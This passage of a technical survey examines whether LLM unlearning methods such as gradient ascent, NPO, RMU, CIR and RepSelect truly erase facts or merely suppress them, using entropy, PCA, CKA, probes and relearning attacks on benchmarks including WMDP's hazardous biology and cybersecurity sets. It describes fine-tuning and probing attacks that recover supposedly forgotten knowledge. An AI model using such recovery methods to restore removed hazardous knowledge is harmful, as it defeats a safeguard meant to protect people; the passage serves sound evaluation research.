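|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Rival raised | 5 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
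| All logits times 0.316 | 1.90 | 1.26 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 1.27 |
| Recall blocked | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.08 | 1.05 |

When training raises the probability of "engineer", the correct answer, "mechanic", drops to second place. If a question offered only the other three jobs, "mechanic" would rank first again, with 84% of the remaining probability.

When all the logits shrink, "mechanic" still has the highest one, but you can't tell from the logits why they shrank. The update might have shrunk the output matrix or added an orthogonal vector three times as long as the residual stream. The norm of the residual stream distinguishes the two cases, because it grows only in the second.

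If the model adds that same vector on all 40 forgotten questions, the shared-direction measurement is high as well. The model has then both lengthened its activations and added one direction in a single update, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two it did. A model can also take one route after another. If gradient ascent first flattens a distribution and later sharpens it around a rival, entropy passes back through its original value on the way, so a normal entropy at one checkpoint is weak evidence of which route the model took.

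In the last row, the logits look like those of a model that never learned the father's job. The model may have lost the fact, or a vector may be stopping the relevant neurons from firing, and no measurement of the output can tell which. Subtracting a direction estimated from questions about other authors might bring back "mechanic", which would indicate that the fact was suppressed. If it doesn't, the fact may be gone, or the model may suppress it in a way specific to that question.

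### Entropy as a test for obfuscation

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, use entropy to separate removal from methods that bury a fact under false ones. For a fact $F$ linking a subject $X$ to an answer $Y$ by a relation $R$, such as a person's birthplace, they require

$$H_\theta(Y\mid X,R;\mathcal D)\approx H_\theta(Y\mid X,R;\mathcal D\setminus F)$$

A model that has unlearned a fact should be as uncertain about it as one trained on the same data $\mathcal D$ without the fact. Obfuscation moves probability to a limited set of wrong answers, so an obfuscated model's entropy will probably stay below that level. The original fact is also likely to resurface when a question rules out those wrong answers.

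They made Llama 3.1 8B forget real people from Wikipedia, two at a time, and then asked yes/no and multiple-choice questions. One method, WHP+, trained the model on passages about other people with the forgotten person's name swapped in. Their own method, DF-MCQ, trained it to give equal probability to every option in automatically generated questions. With five options, entropy can't exceed 1.61:

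| Model | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 0.18 |
| WHP+ | 37% | 1.10 |
| DF-MCQ | 19% | 1.61 |

WHP+ left accuracy well above the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that some facts survived. Accuracy ranged from 18% to 72% across pairs of people. The yes/no results are harder to use because the WHP+ model answered "yes" to every question about a forgotten person, whether the correct answer was yes or no.

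The result for DF-MCQ is weaker evidence of removal than it looks. The method trains directly for a flat distribution over options, so an entropy of 1.61 shows only that the training worked. Rescaling the logits can also raise entropy. In the Nakamura example, the model with the highest entropy still ranks "mechanic" first. Rescaling alone would have left accuracy at 74%, so DF-MCQ must also have reordered the options, but tiny changes can do that when the options are nearly tied.

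Sun and colleagues also count refusals as a sign of unlearning, and the DF-MCQ model refused 93% of open-ended questions about the forgotten people. But a model that adds a refusal direction would also refuse these questions while keeping its knowledge. They ran no relearning test, and they concede that there is no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning.

### Comparing layers with PCA and CKA

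In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu and colleagues compare the models' internal representations directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They use it in two ways at each layer:

- PCA similarity is the cosine between the first principal components of the original and unlearned models.
- PCA shift is how far the average activation moves along the original model's first two components. Averaging the size of this shift over all layers gives the mean PCA distance.

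CKA compares how the prompts relate to one another. If $X$ and $Y$ hold a layer's activations before and after unlearning, with one row per prompt, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(K_Y^2)}},\qquad K_X=HXX^\top H$$

where $H$ subtracts the average over prompts. Each entry of $K_X$ is the dot product between two prompts' centered activations. A fourth measure, Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to each weight, and it shows how strongly the predictions depend on that weight.

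CKA can completely miss simple routes. Suppose unlearning multiplies every activation by $a$ and adds the same vector $r$ on every prompt. CKA stays at exactly 1 because centering removes $r$ and the factor $a$ cancels. PCA similarity also stays at 1. Mixing forget and retain prompts in one set helps, because a vector that the model adds only on forget prompts then separates the two groups and lowers CKA.

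PCA shift can detect only the part of an added vector that lies along two directions. A random vector of length 30 in a 4,096-dimensional stream typically has a component of about 0.5 along any given direction, so PCA shift would miss almost all of it. The norm and the shared-direction share don't have this limitation.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues applied these measures to Yi-6B on scientific abstracts and GitHub code, and to Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. They tested gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with ordinary retain training, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain data, NPO with and without that penalty, and training on random labels. On mathematics, they tested only gradient ascent, NPO and random labels.

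Forgetting is catastrophic if accuracy collapses on the retain set as well as the forget set, and reversible if brief fine-tuning nearly restores accuracy on the forget set. Unlearning aims for forgetting that is irreversible and non-catastrophic.

One unlearning request on Yi-6B produced reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. Accuracy on the forget set fell by 1 to 21 points, depending on the method and learning rate, and relearning restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. CKA and PCA similarity stayed near 1, with small dips in the earliest and last layers.

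With 100 successive requests, gradient ascent gave very different results depending on the learning rate. The original model's forget accuracy was 78.9%.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | PCA distance after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

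Accuracy had collapsed in all three runs, but the PCA distance, measured before any relearning, identified the one that would not recover. But that run is a poor example of removal, because it also scored zero on school-level mathematics and did no better than guessing on common-sense questions, so its weights had lost nearly everything.

Activation distances aren't comparable across models. Yi-6B recovered to about 79% accuracy after its activations moved a distance of 31.7, while Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.2% after a distance of 33.9. On TOFU, Yi-6B's activations moved much less, reaching a distance of 12.0 at the highest learning rate.

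Reversibility also depends on the relearning data. The Yi-6B model with a distance of 31.7 had a forget accuracy of zero, and a sample one-tenth the size of the forget set gave these results:

- Forget texts brought accuracy back to 67%.
- Retain texts and unrelated texts left it near zero.

After fine-tuning on samples as large as the forget set, accuracy was 79% with forget texts, 76% with retain texts, and 66% with unrelated texts. Some of the 66% may reflect recovered general language ability, since the original model scored 65.5% on the retain set. Four recovery attempts without fine-tuning, including jailbreak prompts and rounding the weights to four bits, all left accuracy below 0.1%. A model may therefore still hold information that prompts fail to recover.

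Xu and colleagues found one candidate for the ideal case. They combined gradient ascent and retain training with WAGLE, which updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. Forget accuracy fell to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5% after fine-tuning on unrelated data, while retain accuracy ended at 53.5%, down 12 points. They call this "seemingly" irreversible, but they tested relearning only on retain or unrelated texts. In their other experiments, relearning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

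### How small changes near the output mislead

Their explanation for the reversible cases is that a small change in the weights, $\delta$, can move the output a long way:

$$\log p_{\theta+\delta}(y\mid x)\approx \log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\delta$$

If the last layers have large gradients, a small update to them can sharply reduce accuracy without changing the representations in earlier layers. For example, normalizing a 4,096-dimensional residual stream gives the final vector a length of 64, before the learned constants are applied. Moving the answer's row of the output matrix by 0.05 in the direction opposite that vector lowers the answer's logit by 3.2. This cuts the answer's odds about 25-fold without changing any hidden layer.

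The formula applies to weights in every layer, so it doesn't show that the last layers are responsible. Xu and colleagues extend the argument with a simplified network that has no residual stream or normalization. In this network, small updates act separately but large ones compound across layers. That behavior fits their measurements, but the measurements don't establish that the lower layers were untouched, because CKA can stay near 1 under several of these routes.

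The same sensitivity distorts a common privacy test, which uses the probabilities of a text's least likely tokens to predict whether the text was in the training data. After the most aggressive run in the table, the test's score fell from 70.8 to 26.1 (50 is chance). Relearning raised it to 74.5, above the original, although forget accuracy was still only 2.1%. Xu and colleagues suggest that probabilities recovered faster on the forget set than on the retain set, which made the two sets easier to tell apart without restoring any ability.

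### What image classifiers add

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (April 2026), Gao, Unal and colleagues tested whether forgetting can come from the last layer alone. They made image classifiers forget whole classes of pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, training with random labels cut accuracy on one forgotten class from 94% to zero. They then froze the network and trained a new final layer on its features, a procedure called linear probing. Accuracy on the forgotten class returned to 92.5%.

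Next, they restricted unlearning to the final layer. Accuracy on the forgotten class again fell to zero, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, compared with 92.9% when every layer could change. The features were identical to the original model's, so this version only suppressed the forgotten class.

The final layer has one weight vector per class, which normally points toward that class's average feature vector. Unlearning turned the forgotten class's weight vector away from its average, $\mu_k$, and left the others mostly aligned with theirs. Gao and colleagues prove that, for an idealized classifier with fixed and evenly spaced class averages, gradient ascent reverses the forgotten class's weight vector and adds some of $\mu_k$ to all the others. This matches the pattern of lowering an answer's logit and raising those of the other answers.

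A language model's output matrix also scores each token by a dot product with the final vector, so the same suppression is possible there. It would do more damage, though, because a language model still has to write "mechanic" in sentences about other people, whereas a classifier that has forgotten airplanes never needs to predict "airplane" again. The proof also doesn't apply to language models, because evenly spacing 128,000 token averages would take 127,999 dimensions, and a residual stream has only a few thousand.

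The study's control is its most useful part for language models because it shows that a high probe score doesn't prove memory. A CIFAR-10 classifier retrained without airplanes still reached 77% on them under linear probing, because features learned from other images also distinguish airplanes. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, a model retrained without one class scored 85% on that class, above the original model's 75%. Facts that nobody could guess, such as a fictitious father's job, make a better test.

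### Reading hidden layers with probes

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* applies this kind of probing to language models. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used 80% of the forget questions to train a new output matrix for each layer of an unlearned model, then used each matrix to generate answers to the remaining questions. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, these probes generally recovered more knowledge than appeared in the models' own outputs. When asked what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while a probe on one of its late layers gave the correct year, 2005.

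On WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, RMU appeared to unlearn better than NPO, with 31.2% accuracy against 42.5%, but free-form probes recovered substantially more hazardous content from the RMU model. Similarly, *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that some methods reach 0% forget accuracy even though the forgotten information can still be fully restored, and it recommends checking each layer.

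A successful probe shows that information remains in the model but not which route hid it. The probe can also pick up patterns from its own training questions, so its results need to be compared with those from a retrained model, as in the image study.

A probe that fails to recover information doesn't show that the information was removed, either. Reisizadeh and colleagues' unlearning method, PARS, trains a model to defeat such probes. On TOFU, PARS leaked less than NPO at first, scoring 13.0 against 18.6 on a measure of how often the model's answers imply the true ones, but both scored 20.4 after relearning. PARS did better on MUSE's news articles, where word-for-word recall after relearning was 26.8, compared with 41.5 for NPO.

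## The case that the gradient favours what forget examples share

Training may lead a model to a particular way of lowering forget-text likelihood because weight updates affect features that the forget examples share, both with one another and with many texts the model should keep.

Sondej and Yang make the case for this explanation in the paper that introduced their dot-product loss. They note that there are many ways to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is". The model could lose the link between France and Paris, but it could also lose the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer follows "is". They argue that ordinary unlearning mostly damages this kind of general knowledge, which other texts also rely on. Later fine-tuning on texts from the same field repairs that knowledge, and the forgotten answers return with it.

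In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) summarise the argument as "Unlearning is reversible because it writes where the attacker reads". They criticise earlier work for changing the training objective without considering where in the model the resulting edits would occur.

### Averaging 400 gradients

Simple arithmetic shows why updates might land on common features. Take a forget set of 400 examples, the size of TOFU's 10% split. Let the gradient of the forget loss on example $i$ be $g_i = s + p_i$, where $s$ is the same for every example and $p_i$ is private to that one. Suppose $s$ has length 1, each $p_i$ has length 3, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another. The private part then makes up 9 of the 10 units of each example's squared gradient, or 90%. But gradient descent follows the average:

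$$\bar g = s + \frac{1}{400}\sum_{i=1}^{400} p_i, \qquad \lVert\bar g\rVert^2 = 1 + \frac{9}{400} = 1.0225$$

Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the private parts to a combined length of 0.15, so they make up only 2.2% of the averaged gradient's squared length. The weights move 133 times as far along $s$ as along any one private part, and almost all of the fall in each text's probability comes from the movement along $s$.

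With $m$ examples, the private share of the average is $9/(m+9)$:

| Examples in the forget set | Private share of the average gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 40 (TOFU's 1% split) | 18% |
| 200 (5% split) | 4.3% |
| 400 (10% split) | 2.2% |

The model therefore predicts that unlearning a handful of facts should affect the facts themselves more than unlearning hundreds at once. The effect also occurs when training in small batches. A step on a single example is 90% private, but one pass through the data adds up 400 steps along $s$ and takes only one along each $p_i$.

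Chatterjee (2020) proposed this averaging effect in *Coherent Gradients* to explain why neural networks that could memorize their training data learn general patterns instead. He tested it by training a small network to classify handwritten digits after shuffling the labels of some training images. The network learned the images with correct labels faster than those with shuffled labels, and training slowed as he shuffled more. Both results fit the idea that similar examples reinforce one another's gradients.

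Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, turned the idea into a measurement, which they call coherence:

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[g_i]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\alpha$ by the number of examples gives the number of examples that a step on one example helps, including that example. In the 400-example toy model this is 40.9, because a step helps its own example fully and each of the 399 others 10% as much. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the value peaked at about 40 in a sample of 50,000 photographs and stayed near 20 while the loss was falling. This is far less sharing per pair of examples than the toy model assumes, but the examples in a forget set are also far more alike than those in a collection of photographs.

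### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Related work shows that classifiers trained by gradient descent can ignore useful features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half identified the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their outputs. Yet one of these networks reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues call a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to use it. They prove the bias towards simple features for a network with one hidden layer, and they observed it in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on synthetic data.

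Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations rely on semi-synthetic data, where features are easier to define. The bias is also towards simple features, which need not be the shared ones. The network relies on the handwritten digits because they are easy to classify, even though the photographs are just as informative about every example.

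Gradient starvation is closer to the averaging argument. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term to describe how the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones in a simplified network. Once the network classifies an example correctly from a frequent feature, the example's loss and gradient are small, so training on it does little to teach the network its other features.

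*Gradient Starvation* (2020) made this precise for two overlapping features. If $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature in the training data and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)} < 0$$

so strengthening the first feature weakens the response to the second. The proof covers very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights, with two classes. In an experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two groups of points in a plane. When a slight shift of the points made a straight line sufficient, the network stopped using the vertical axis.

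In unlearning, this reasoning fits NPO better than gradient ascent. NPO's weight on a text fades as the text becomes less likely, regardless of which change lowered its likelihood. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight halves once the log-probability has dropped by 11. If the gradients in the 400-example model stayed fixed, the private parts would have contributed only about 0.24 of that 11, and the push on them would already be fading. Under gradient ascent, the private parts keep receiving their small push, but the model moves 133 times as far along the shared direction and will probably break before the private parts contribute much.

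None of these studies involved unlearning or a language model. They trained classifiers that had to learn features starting from random weights, whereas unlearning starts from a model that already has both the general features and the facts.

### Paris and Madrid

Sondej and Yang measured the overlap between facts in a language model. Each weight matrix $W$ in an MLP layer takes in an activation vector $a$, and backpropagation delivers a gradient $g$ at its output. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, for one token, is the product $g\,a^{\top}$. The similarity between the updates for two facts is therefore a product as well:

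$$\cos(g_1a_1^{\top},\,g_2a_2^{\top}) = \cos(g_1,g_2)\,\cos(a_1,a_2)$$

Two facts interfere only if both their activations and their output gradients are alike. An update similarity of 84% would need, for instance, about 92% similarity in each.

That was the figure they found in Llama 3.2 1B between "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid". They describe it as unlearning Madrid 84% as strongly as Paris. Strictly, it is the cosine similarity between the two weight updates. They did not unlearn Paris and then ask about Madrid, so it predicts the effect of a small first step and says nothing about recall after a full run. Their other comparisons show what drives the overlap:

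| Sentence compared with "The capital of France is Paris" | Similarity of the updates |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The same fact in German | 54% |
| The same fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The same fact in Russian | 16% |
| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
| The same fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

Wording matters more than meaning here. The Portuguese sentence states the same fact as the English one and even ends in the same word, but its update overlaps less with the English one than the update for "Salt contains sodium" does. This agrees with *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, which argues that similar syntax, more than a similar topic, brings forgotten texts back. The 400-example model sets the similarity between any two examples at 10%, the same as for the salt sentence, so it assumes no more overlap than exists between facts about chemistry and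 geography. Forget sets written to a template probably overlap much more.

An update is a product of two vectors, so the unwanted overlap appears as whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. When Sondej and Yang filtered the Paris update weight by weight, as methods that mask gradients by sign do, it still damaged Madrid 33% as much as it affected a paraphrase of the Paris fact. Filtering whole rows and columns cut this to 5%.

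Their method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), applies the same idea to directions. It collects the activations entering each MLP module and the gradients arriving at its output, and finds the principal components of both. It removes the mean and the top 24 components from each activation, and the mean and the top 36 from each gradient, then multiplies what remains to get the weight update. The removal should leave only the part specific to each fact, assuming that whatever recurs across many texts is irrelevant to any one fact.

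They tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning the unlearned model on 80% of the WMDP facts and measuring accuracy on the rest. CIR reduced accuracy after this attack by 80 times as much as the better of two baselines on biology questions, and by 30 times as much on cybersecurity questions. Unlearning with CIR also stopped once loss on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen 0.1%, while the baselines were allowed a rise of up to 3%. The ratios are large mainly because the baselines barely reduced accuracy after the attack. Some of the improvement also comes from CIR's loss function, since the baselines used cross-entropy or cosine similarity.

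### The 0.1% threshold

Sondej and Yang also claim that damage to retain-set performance predicts how much an attacker will recover. They examined 50 unlearning runs on WMDP-Cyber, using many variants of CIR, and applied the same fine-tuning attack after each run. For each run, they recorded the accuracy when the retain loss first rose 0.1% above its starting value. Accuracy kept falling as unlearning continued past that point. The attack usually reversed this later forgetting, but it never raised accuracy above its level at the threshold.

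When they later let CIR run until Wikipedia loss had risen by 1%, accuracy after the attack improved very little. The model's probability of generating the harmful answers was still falling, so there was more left to unlearn. They think Deeb and Roger found almost no lasting forgetting because they allowed the retain loss to rise by 5%.

The 0.1% threshold is uncertain. Sondej and Yang chose it by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, and all 50 runs used CIR on one model and one dataset. Damage also accumulates over a run, so the reversible forgetting always comes later than the rest. The 50 runs therefore can't show whether forgetting is reversible because of the damage or because of how late in the run it happens. Sondej and colleagues reported that longer runs of their newer method forgot more before the attack but were less robust after it, which fits either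 explanation equally well.

### RepSelect

RepSelect extends CIR, and its paper also measures where other methods put their updates. Sondej and colleagues computed the principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's activations on WMDP's biology texts, using the activations entering the MLP modules at layer 10. The top components correspond to broad content, such as "virus" and "outbreaks", or to very common English words, while components far down the ranking respond to details of particular facts. They report that the top 50 components account for 36.4% of the variance in activations on retain texts.

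They then measured how much of each weight change $\Delta W$ acts on those 50 directions:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\,V_{50}\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W\,V\rVert^2}$$

The columns of $V$ are all the analysed components, and $V_{50}$ holds the first 50. For the four unlearning baselines, 33% to 41% of the measured update fell within $V_{50}$. The share was 34% for a simulated attacker who fine-tuned on forget data for 50 steps, and about 6% for RepSelect. On Qwen 3.5 9B, the shares were 50% to 62% for the baselines and the attacker, and about 4% for RepSelect.

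The denominator covers only the leading components, which were the top 400 in the paper's analysis of smaller models. If the change were spread evenly over 400 directions, 12.5% of it would fall in the top 50. The baselines put about three times that share there, but the measurement excludes any change outside the 400.

The 36.4% also conflicts with a more detailed table in the same paper, where the top 100 components together account for only 14.4% of retain variance. If the 36.4% is a share of the variance within the 400 analysed directions, the Llama numbers roughly agree, but the equivalent Qwen numbers don't.

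To unlearn, RepSelect first trains a small temporary adapter on the forget set, so that harmful behavior the model normally holds back becomes active. It then goes through the forget set once, adding up the weight gradients without applying them. A singular value decomposition of this total gives its strongest directions $v_i$ and their strengths $\lambda_i$. RepSelect damps the top $k$ of them, 512 by default:

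$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\,v_i$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $k$ strengths. The method multiplies each component of $a$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, so the component along a direction 40 times as strong as the weakest keeps 2.5% of its size, and the component along the weakest is unchanged. The method damps the output gradients in the same way and makes a single update.

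Damping one side gives all $k$ directions the same strength, $\lambda_{\min}$. Damping both sides gives direction $i$ a strength of $\lambda_{\min}^2/\lambda_i$, which reverses the original order, so the strongest direction gets the smallest update. In the 400-example model, damping one side raises the private share from 2.2% to 99.8% if the shared part and the 400 private parts are separate directions of the averaged gradient.

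Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five common methods, including gradient difference, NPO and RMU, on three models and five forget sets. The forget sets covered hazardous knowledge, facts about famous people, sycophancy and answers about animal abuse. Each run stopped once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted from the original model's by a small fixed amount. After fine-tuning on related material, RepSelect's drop in answer probability was 4 to 40 times as large as the best baseline's across all 15 combinations of model and forget set, with a median of 10.

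Results for Llama 3.1 8B on biology questions show what lies behind such a ratio:

| Model | Answer probability before the attack | After fine-tuning on related facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

After the attack, RepSelect's drop is 13.0 points and NPO's is 2.0, a ratio of 6.5. The ratio was already 6.1 before the attack, and nearly all of NPO's small drop survived. In this case, then, RepSelect won because it could forget far more within the damage limit, and the attack raised the ratio only slightly.

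The animal-abuse results fit the argument about reversibility better. Several baselines initially forgot about as much as RepSelect, but fine-tuning completely undid their forgetting. RepSelect's lasting effect was also modest. On Llama, fine-tuning raised the RepSelect model's per-token probability of harmful answers from 12.8% to 17.8%, above the original model's 15.6% before fine-tuning. RepSelect still did better than the original model after both were fine-tuned, because the same fine-tuning raised the original model's probability above 17.8%.

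### Whether overlap with an attacker shows a cause

Baselines and attackers change the same 50 directions, but this is weak evidence that the overlap makes unlearning reversible. Fine-tuning on forget texts and gradient ascent on them follow nearly the same gradient with opposite signs. Both gradients include the activations as a factor, so both are large wherever activations vary most. The overlap would therefore appear even if reversibility had another cause. A useful control would be a fine-tuning run that doesn't restore the forgotten answers. If that run also put a third of its update into the top 50 directions, the overlap would not explain reversibility.

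Two updates can also occupy the same 50 input directions and still be nearly unrelated, because each direction feeds thousands of outputs. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) compared the directions of the updates themselves in small networks that compute logical clauses. It erased one clause, fine-tuned on unrelated ones, and measured the fraction of the fine-tuning change that ran parallel to the erasure. That fraction was close to 1 throughout, which suggests that fine-tuning on unrelated clauses reversed the edit. However, the vectors compared had only as many entries as the clause has variables, and short vectors line up by chance much more easily than large weight matrices do.

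*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from a separate group, followed activations instead of weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent changed activations mostly along the leading principal components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there, but much less along minor components. The paper derives both results from a linear approximation. The squared change along component $k$ is roughly proportional to its variance $\sigma_k^2$, and after $T$ relearning steps the fraction recovered is about

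$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

for some constant $c$. If a leading component has recovered by 95%, a component with a hundredth of its variance has recovered by only 3%.

According to this derivation, unlearning and relearning are both fast along the leading components because variance is high there. A few steps of relearning would therefore undo the forgetting achieved by a few steps of unlearning. But the formula assumes that the attacker's texts have the same leading components as the forget set. It also describes only how activations move, so it doesn't show that relearning restores the facts.

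Interventions give better evidence because they show what happens when the location of the update changes. The same group removed the leading components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. With RMU alone, this barely lowered cybersecurity accuracy after relearning, from 54.6% to 53.9%. Added to CIR, which filters the weight update itself, it lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 43.3%. Evidently, changing which directions the loss penalizes doesn't keep the weight update out of the other directions.

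In the cleanest test, Sondej and colleagues confined the unlearning update to one band of components at a time, from the strongest down to everything beyond the top 1,024. Updates in lower-variance bands generally produced more forgetting before the attack, and the attack undid less of it. That alone might simply mean that those bands allow more forgetting for the same damage. But on Qwen with the animal-abuse data, updates in the high-variance bands seemed to produce more forgetting at first, and the attack then undid more of it. We would expect this if the choice of band itself affects how durable the forgetting is, but the pattern appeared for only one model on one dataset.

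They also offer a proof, which adds less than the experiments. They assume that the attacker's update is proportional to the forget gradient, and conclude that only a small part of it can affect an edit made outside the top $k$ directions, so the attacker would not reverse the edit. But the attacker could raise the answer's probability through the top directions without reversing the edit.

### Shared directions that aren't cheap routes

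Even if the gradient concentrates on what forget examples share, the shared part could contain the facts. The 20 TOFU questions about Takashi Nakamura all include his name. If an MLP layer responds to that name by outputting a single vector that carries several facts about him, deleting the vector removes those facts, and the gradients from all 20 questions favour deleting it. If each example in the 400-example model also had a part of length 1 that it shared only with the 19 others about the same author, these parts, averaged over 20 authors, would contribute 0.05 to the squared length. That is more than twice the 0.0225 from the parts private to each example, but only a twentieth of the contribution from the part common to all 400.

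When the aim is to unlearn a tendency such as cruelty or flattery, what the forget examples share is what should be removed. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that their assumption suits facts, which are rare, and that harmful tendencies may use representations common to many texts. Chatterjee and Zielinski likewise treat shared directions as valuable, because changes along them carry over to examples outside the training set.

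It therefore matters whether the directions to avoid are those that forget examples share with one another or those they share with retain texts. The top components in Sondej and colleagues' analysis are shared in both ways. In Llama, the ten strongest hold 19.3% of the variance on forget texts and 4.5% on retain texts, a ratio of 4.3, while the ratio for components 300 to 400 is only 1.4. Retain texts use the top directions heavily, but by this measure those directions are more specific to the forget set than the weaker ones. This does not fit well with the paper's description of the weaker ones as forget-specific. The weaker components probably hold details of single facts, as the private parts do in the 400-example model.

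A later variant of RepSelect finds the directions to damp from the retain set instead of the forget set, and divides by their squared strengths. It did better on famous people, sycophancy and animal abuse in all three models. On Qwen, the probability of forgotten answers about famous people after the attack was 23.8%, compared with 37.5% when the directions came from the forget set with the same squared damping. On WMDP, the two choices were within 0.8 points of each other. Avoiding what retain texts use therefore seems at least as good as avoiding what forget texts share, and it doesn't protect a tendency merely because every forget example shows it.

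A private change can also lower forget-text likelihood without erasing the fact. An update that raises "engineer" above "mechanic" only for the question about Nakamura's father would be as private as an update that erases the father's job. The averaging argument also explains why the usual relearning test can miss masks on individual facts. An attacker who trains on other forgotten facts gets a strong gradient along what the forgotten facts share and almost none along the private part of a fact that isn't in the training data.

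Sondej and colleagues tried one attack aimed at such masks. The attacker removed the top 512 directions from its own gradient and trained only in the remaining directions, where RepSelect makes most of its changes. Answer probability rose from 2.0% to 2.7%, less than the 3.8% that ordinary fine-tuning reached. RepSelect may have removed the facts, or it may have masked them separately in so many directions that the attacker couldn't find the right ones using a few hundred related texts. Their tests can't distinguish these possibilities because they score only the model's outputs.

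## Whether suppression is only the first stage

Gradient-based unlearning might remove facts if it ran for longer. On this account, the model first learns quick ways to suppress the forget text, and most experiments end before the slower change to the stored facts has progressed far. Luo, Lee and colleagues saw two such stages in small transformers, and the second took orders of magnitude more steps than the first.

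Some results from real unlearning are consistent with suppression coming first and removal later. Projecting out the directions that RMU adds restores only part of the lost accuracy, and the rest of the loss could come from removal that has just begun. Xu and colleagues found that a model recovered easily after one unlearning request but not after a hundred requests at a high learning rate, although by then it had also lost nearly all its other abilities.

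The opposing account is that the optimizer stalls once it has found an easy way to make the forget texts unlikely. The gradient on the stored facts is then small or zero, so further steps barely change them. Both accounts fit models that no longer give the answers but still store the facts. They differ in what they predict a hundred times as much training would do.

### From the original weights to the unlearned ones

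Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, looked for stages in models that had already finished unlearning. They used gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model. For each method they took the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and mixed them:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u$$

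They evaluated the mixture at 16 evenly spaced values of $t$ from 0 to 1. On MUSE, they scored how closely the model continued the forget texts word for word, how well it answered questions about them, and how well it answered questions about the retain texts. All three scores use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share.

Cheng and Amiri describe a recurring pattern they call "first suppress, then unlearn". Little changed until the weights had moved some distance, and then forgetting began. Word-for-word recitation fell first, and the ability to answer questions fell later, though they don't quantify the gap between the two drops. On TOFU, word overlap with the forgotten answers dropped earlier and more smoothly than the statistical comparison with a retrained model improved.

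A single suppressing change could also make recitation fail before question answering. Suppose that applying a fraction $t$ of the update lowers every answer margin on the forget texts by $8t$. A long memorized passage has some weak tokens, say with a margin of 1, while the answer to a question about a fact in the passage has a margin of 5. Recitation fails at $t = 1/8$, when the weakest token loses its lead, but the answer stays correct until $t = 5/8$. The update in this example removes no facts, so the order comes entirely from the difference between the two tests.

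TOFU's comparison with a retrained model has a delay built in as well. Its p-value depends on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, one for each model's scores. With 400 questions per model, as in the 10% split, the standard approximation gives these values:

| Largest gap between the distributions | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0000000000000005 |
| 0.20 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 |
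| 0.05 | 0.70 |

If the gap closes steadily, the p-value stays near zero for most of that time and then jumps, so the jump looks like a late stage.

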